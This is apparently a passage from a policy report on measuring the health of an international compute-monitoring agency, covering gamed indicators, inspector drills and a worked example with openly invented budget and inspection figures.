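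The number of violations found is a poor indicator of how well a compute monitor or its members are doing, because a monitor that doubled its inspections might find twice as many violations while compliance was improving. Pandemic data have a similar problem. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that better-prepared countries recorded more of their cases and deaths, which made their outbreaks look worse. After correcting for this, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days.

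Scores that countries give themselves need particular caution. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* found that in the early editions of two WHO tools, countries' own scores averaged 20 points above those from outside evaluators. The gap shrank to 6 points in the 2022–2023 editions, at least partly because the questions were better matched. The smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that countries became more honest.

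A monitor would do better to publish its nine readings separately. Averaging them would let a good vacancy rate hide an empty bank account.

### How to flatter an indicator

Everyone whose work an indicator measures has some reason to improve the number, and improving the number is often easier than improving the work:

- An agency with 15 vacancies among 100 posts can abolish ten of the empty ones. Its vacancy rate falls from 15% to less than 6% without anyone being hired.
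- Managers who are behind on inspections can visit small sites near an airport in December, or persuade members to approve a smaller plan.
- Engineers can extend the planned life of old instruments, which makes a backlog of replacements vanish from the figures.
- Operators can leave out sites with problems, as in the test-ban organisation's adjusted figure for its communications network.
- A government can pay most of its dues on 29 June and hold back the rest until the following year.

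Members can easily prevent some of this by fixing the definitions in advance, requiring the agency to publish the unadjusted figure beside any adjusted one, and having an outside auditor do the calculations. Weighting inspections by the compute at each site removes most of the agency's incentive to favor small sites. But however the indicators are defined, they can't show whether an inspector would notice that something was wrong at a site.

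Unannounced exercises can test readiness. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) uses several kinds of test, including proficiency tests for its radionuclide laboratories, but its large field exercise takes years to plan and does not come as a surprise. At the end of 2025, the CTBTO marked everyone on its roster of stand-in inspectors as "pending refresher" until they had passed two timed assessments. The roster had 140 people and another 96 were in training, so a total of 236 would have overstated the number who were ready. The CTBTO also brought in six experts, nominated by six governments, to evaluate its 2024 data centre experiment.

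A compute monitor could test its inspectors by planting errors. Suppose 20 cooperative owners each agree to misreport a few hundred chips, and only an outside examiner knows which sites they are. If inspectors find 12 of the errors on normal visits, the estimated detection rate is 60%. With only 20 tests, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, but that is still better evidence than a count of completed visits.

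The examiner could also call out the standby team without notice and time how long it takes to reach the gate. If each drill took ten people five days, as assumed for challenge inspections, two drills a year would take 100 person-days, slightly less than one inspector's annual time in the field. The drill would test the phone list, travel budget, visas and equipment together, because any of them could delay the team even if a separate report showed no problem.

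Exercises need the host country's consent, so they show what inspectors can do in a cooperative country but not what would happen in one that refuses access, as Iran did.

### An imaginary monitor in its second year

Suppose ten members fund a compute monitor with $200 million a year in dues, and the largest member owes $50 million of that. The monitor has 500 declared sites and plans 2,000 visits a year. By 30 June of its second year, it has received $124 million and spent $100 million. It also has $15 million in a reserve that members are still building. An outside auditor calculates the readings below. The figures are invented, and the trigger levels are illustrative.

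| Indicator | Reading on 30 June | Illustrative trigger | Who acts, and how |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions collected | 62% | Below 65% | **Triggered.** The director-general publishes the list of late payers within a week and contacts each one |
| Months of cash in hand | 2.3 | Below 3 | **Triggered.** The members' council meets within 30 days to approve an order of cuts, with visits to the largest sites last |
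| Largest payer's share | 25% | Above 30% | No action; otherwise the finance committee proposes a cap |
| Voluntary share of core work | 10% | Above 15% | No action; otherwise the finance committee moves the work into the regular budget |
| Vacancy rate | 18% | Above 10% | **Triggered.** The head of personnel gives the director-general a hiring plan with dates |
| Equipment past its planned life | 0% | Above 10% | No action; otherwise the chief engineer presents a replacement plan |
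| Inspections done against plan | 78% (780 of 1,000) | Below 90% | **Triggered.** The head of inspections moves staff to the largest unvisited sites |
| Data availability | 93% | Below 90% | No action; otherwise the chief engineer sends repair teams |
| Coverage of estimated compute | 48%, down from 60% a year earlier | A fall of more than 5 points in a year | **Triggered.** The council decides whether to pay for more inspectors or drop smaller sites |

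The treaty should make these steps automatic. Otherwise, a government withholding its dues could try to keep the subject off the council's agenda.

The director-general should first check whether the largest member has paid. If its $50 million is the missing money and arrives on 1 July, collection rises to 87% and the monitor has more than five months' cash. If the member always pays in October, a loan or a larger reserve would cover the gap. If it has decided not to pay, the council needs to start cutting in July, while it still has enough money to choose what to keep.

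That payment would do little for inspections in the short run. A 22% shortfall in visits is about what one would expect with 18% of posts empty, and recruiting and training new inspectors takes months. Coverage would probably keep falling until they were ready.

The 0% for old equipment is the least reassuring of the good readings, because nothing the monitor owns is more than 18 months old. If its instruments last five years, those it bought in the first year will all need replacing in the sixth. At $12 million a year, it should have set aside $18 million for replacements by now, and the finance committee should check that it has.
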